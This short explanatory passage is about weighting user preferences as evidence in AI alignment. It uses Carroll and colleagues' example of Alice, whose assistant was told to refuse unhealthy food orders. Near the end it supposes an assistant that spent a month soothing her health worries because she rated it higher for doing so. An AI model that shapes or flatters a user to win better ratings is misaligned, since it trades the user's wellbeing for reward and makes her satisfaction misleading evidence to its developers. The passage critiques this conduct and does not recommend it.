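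If developers treat preferences as evidence, they can give them different weights. A considered statement that someone still endorses after two years is stronger evidence than a quick thumbs-up. A choice that the system itself helped to produce is weaker evidence, like a desire that a firm's own advertising created.

Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. A rule that always follows her first request, or always her latest, ignores why her request changed. She may have recovered or may just be hungry, and the assistant could ask. But if it has spent the past month soothing her health worries because she rated it higher when it did, her new request is poor evidence that she is better off with the fast food. She may still be entitled to order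 it, but the assistant's developers cannot cite her satisfaction as proof that it served her well.
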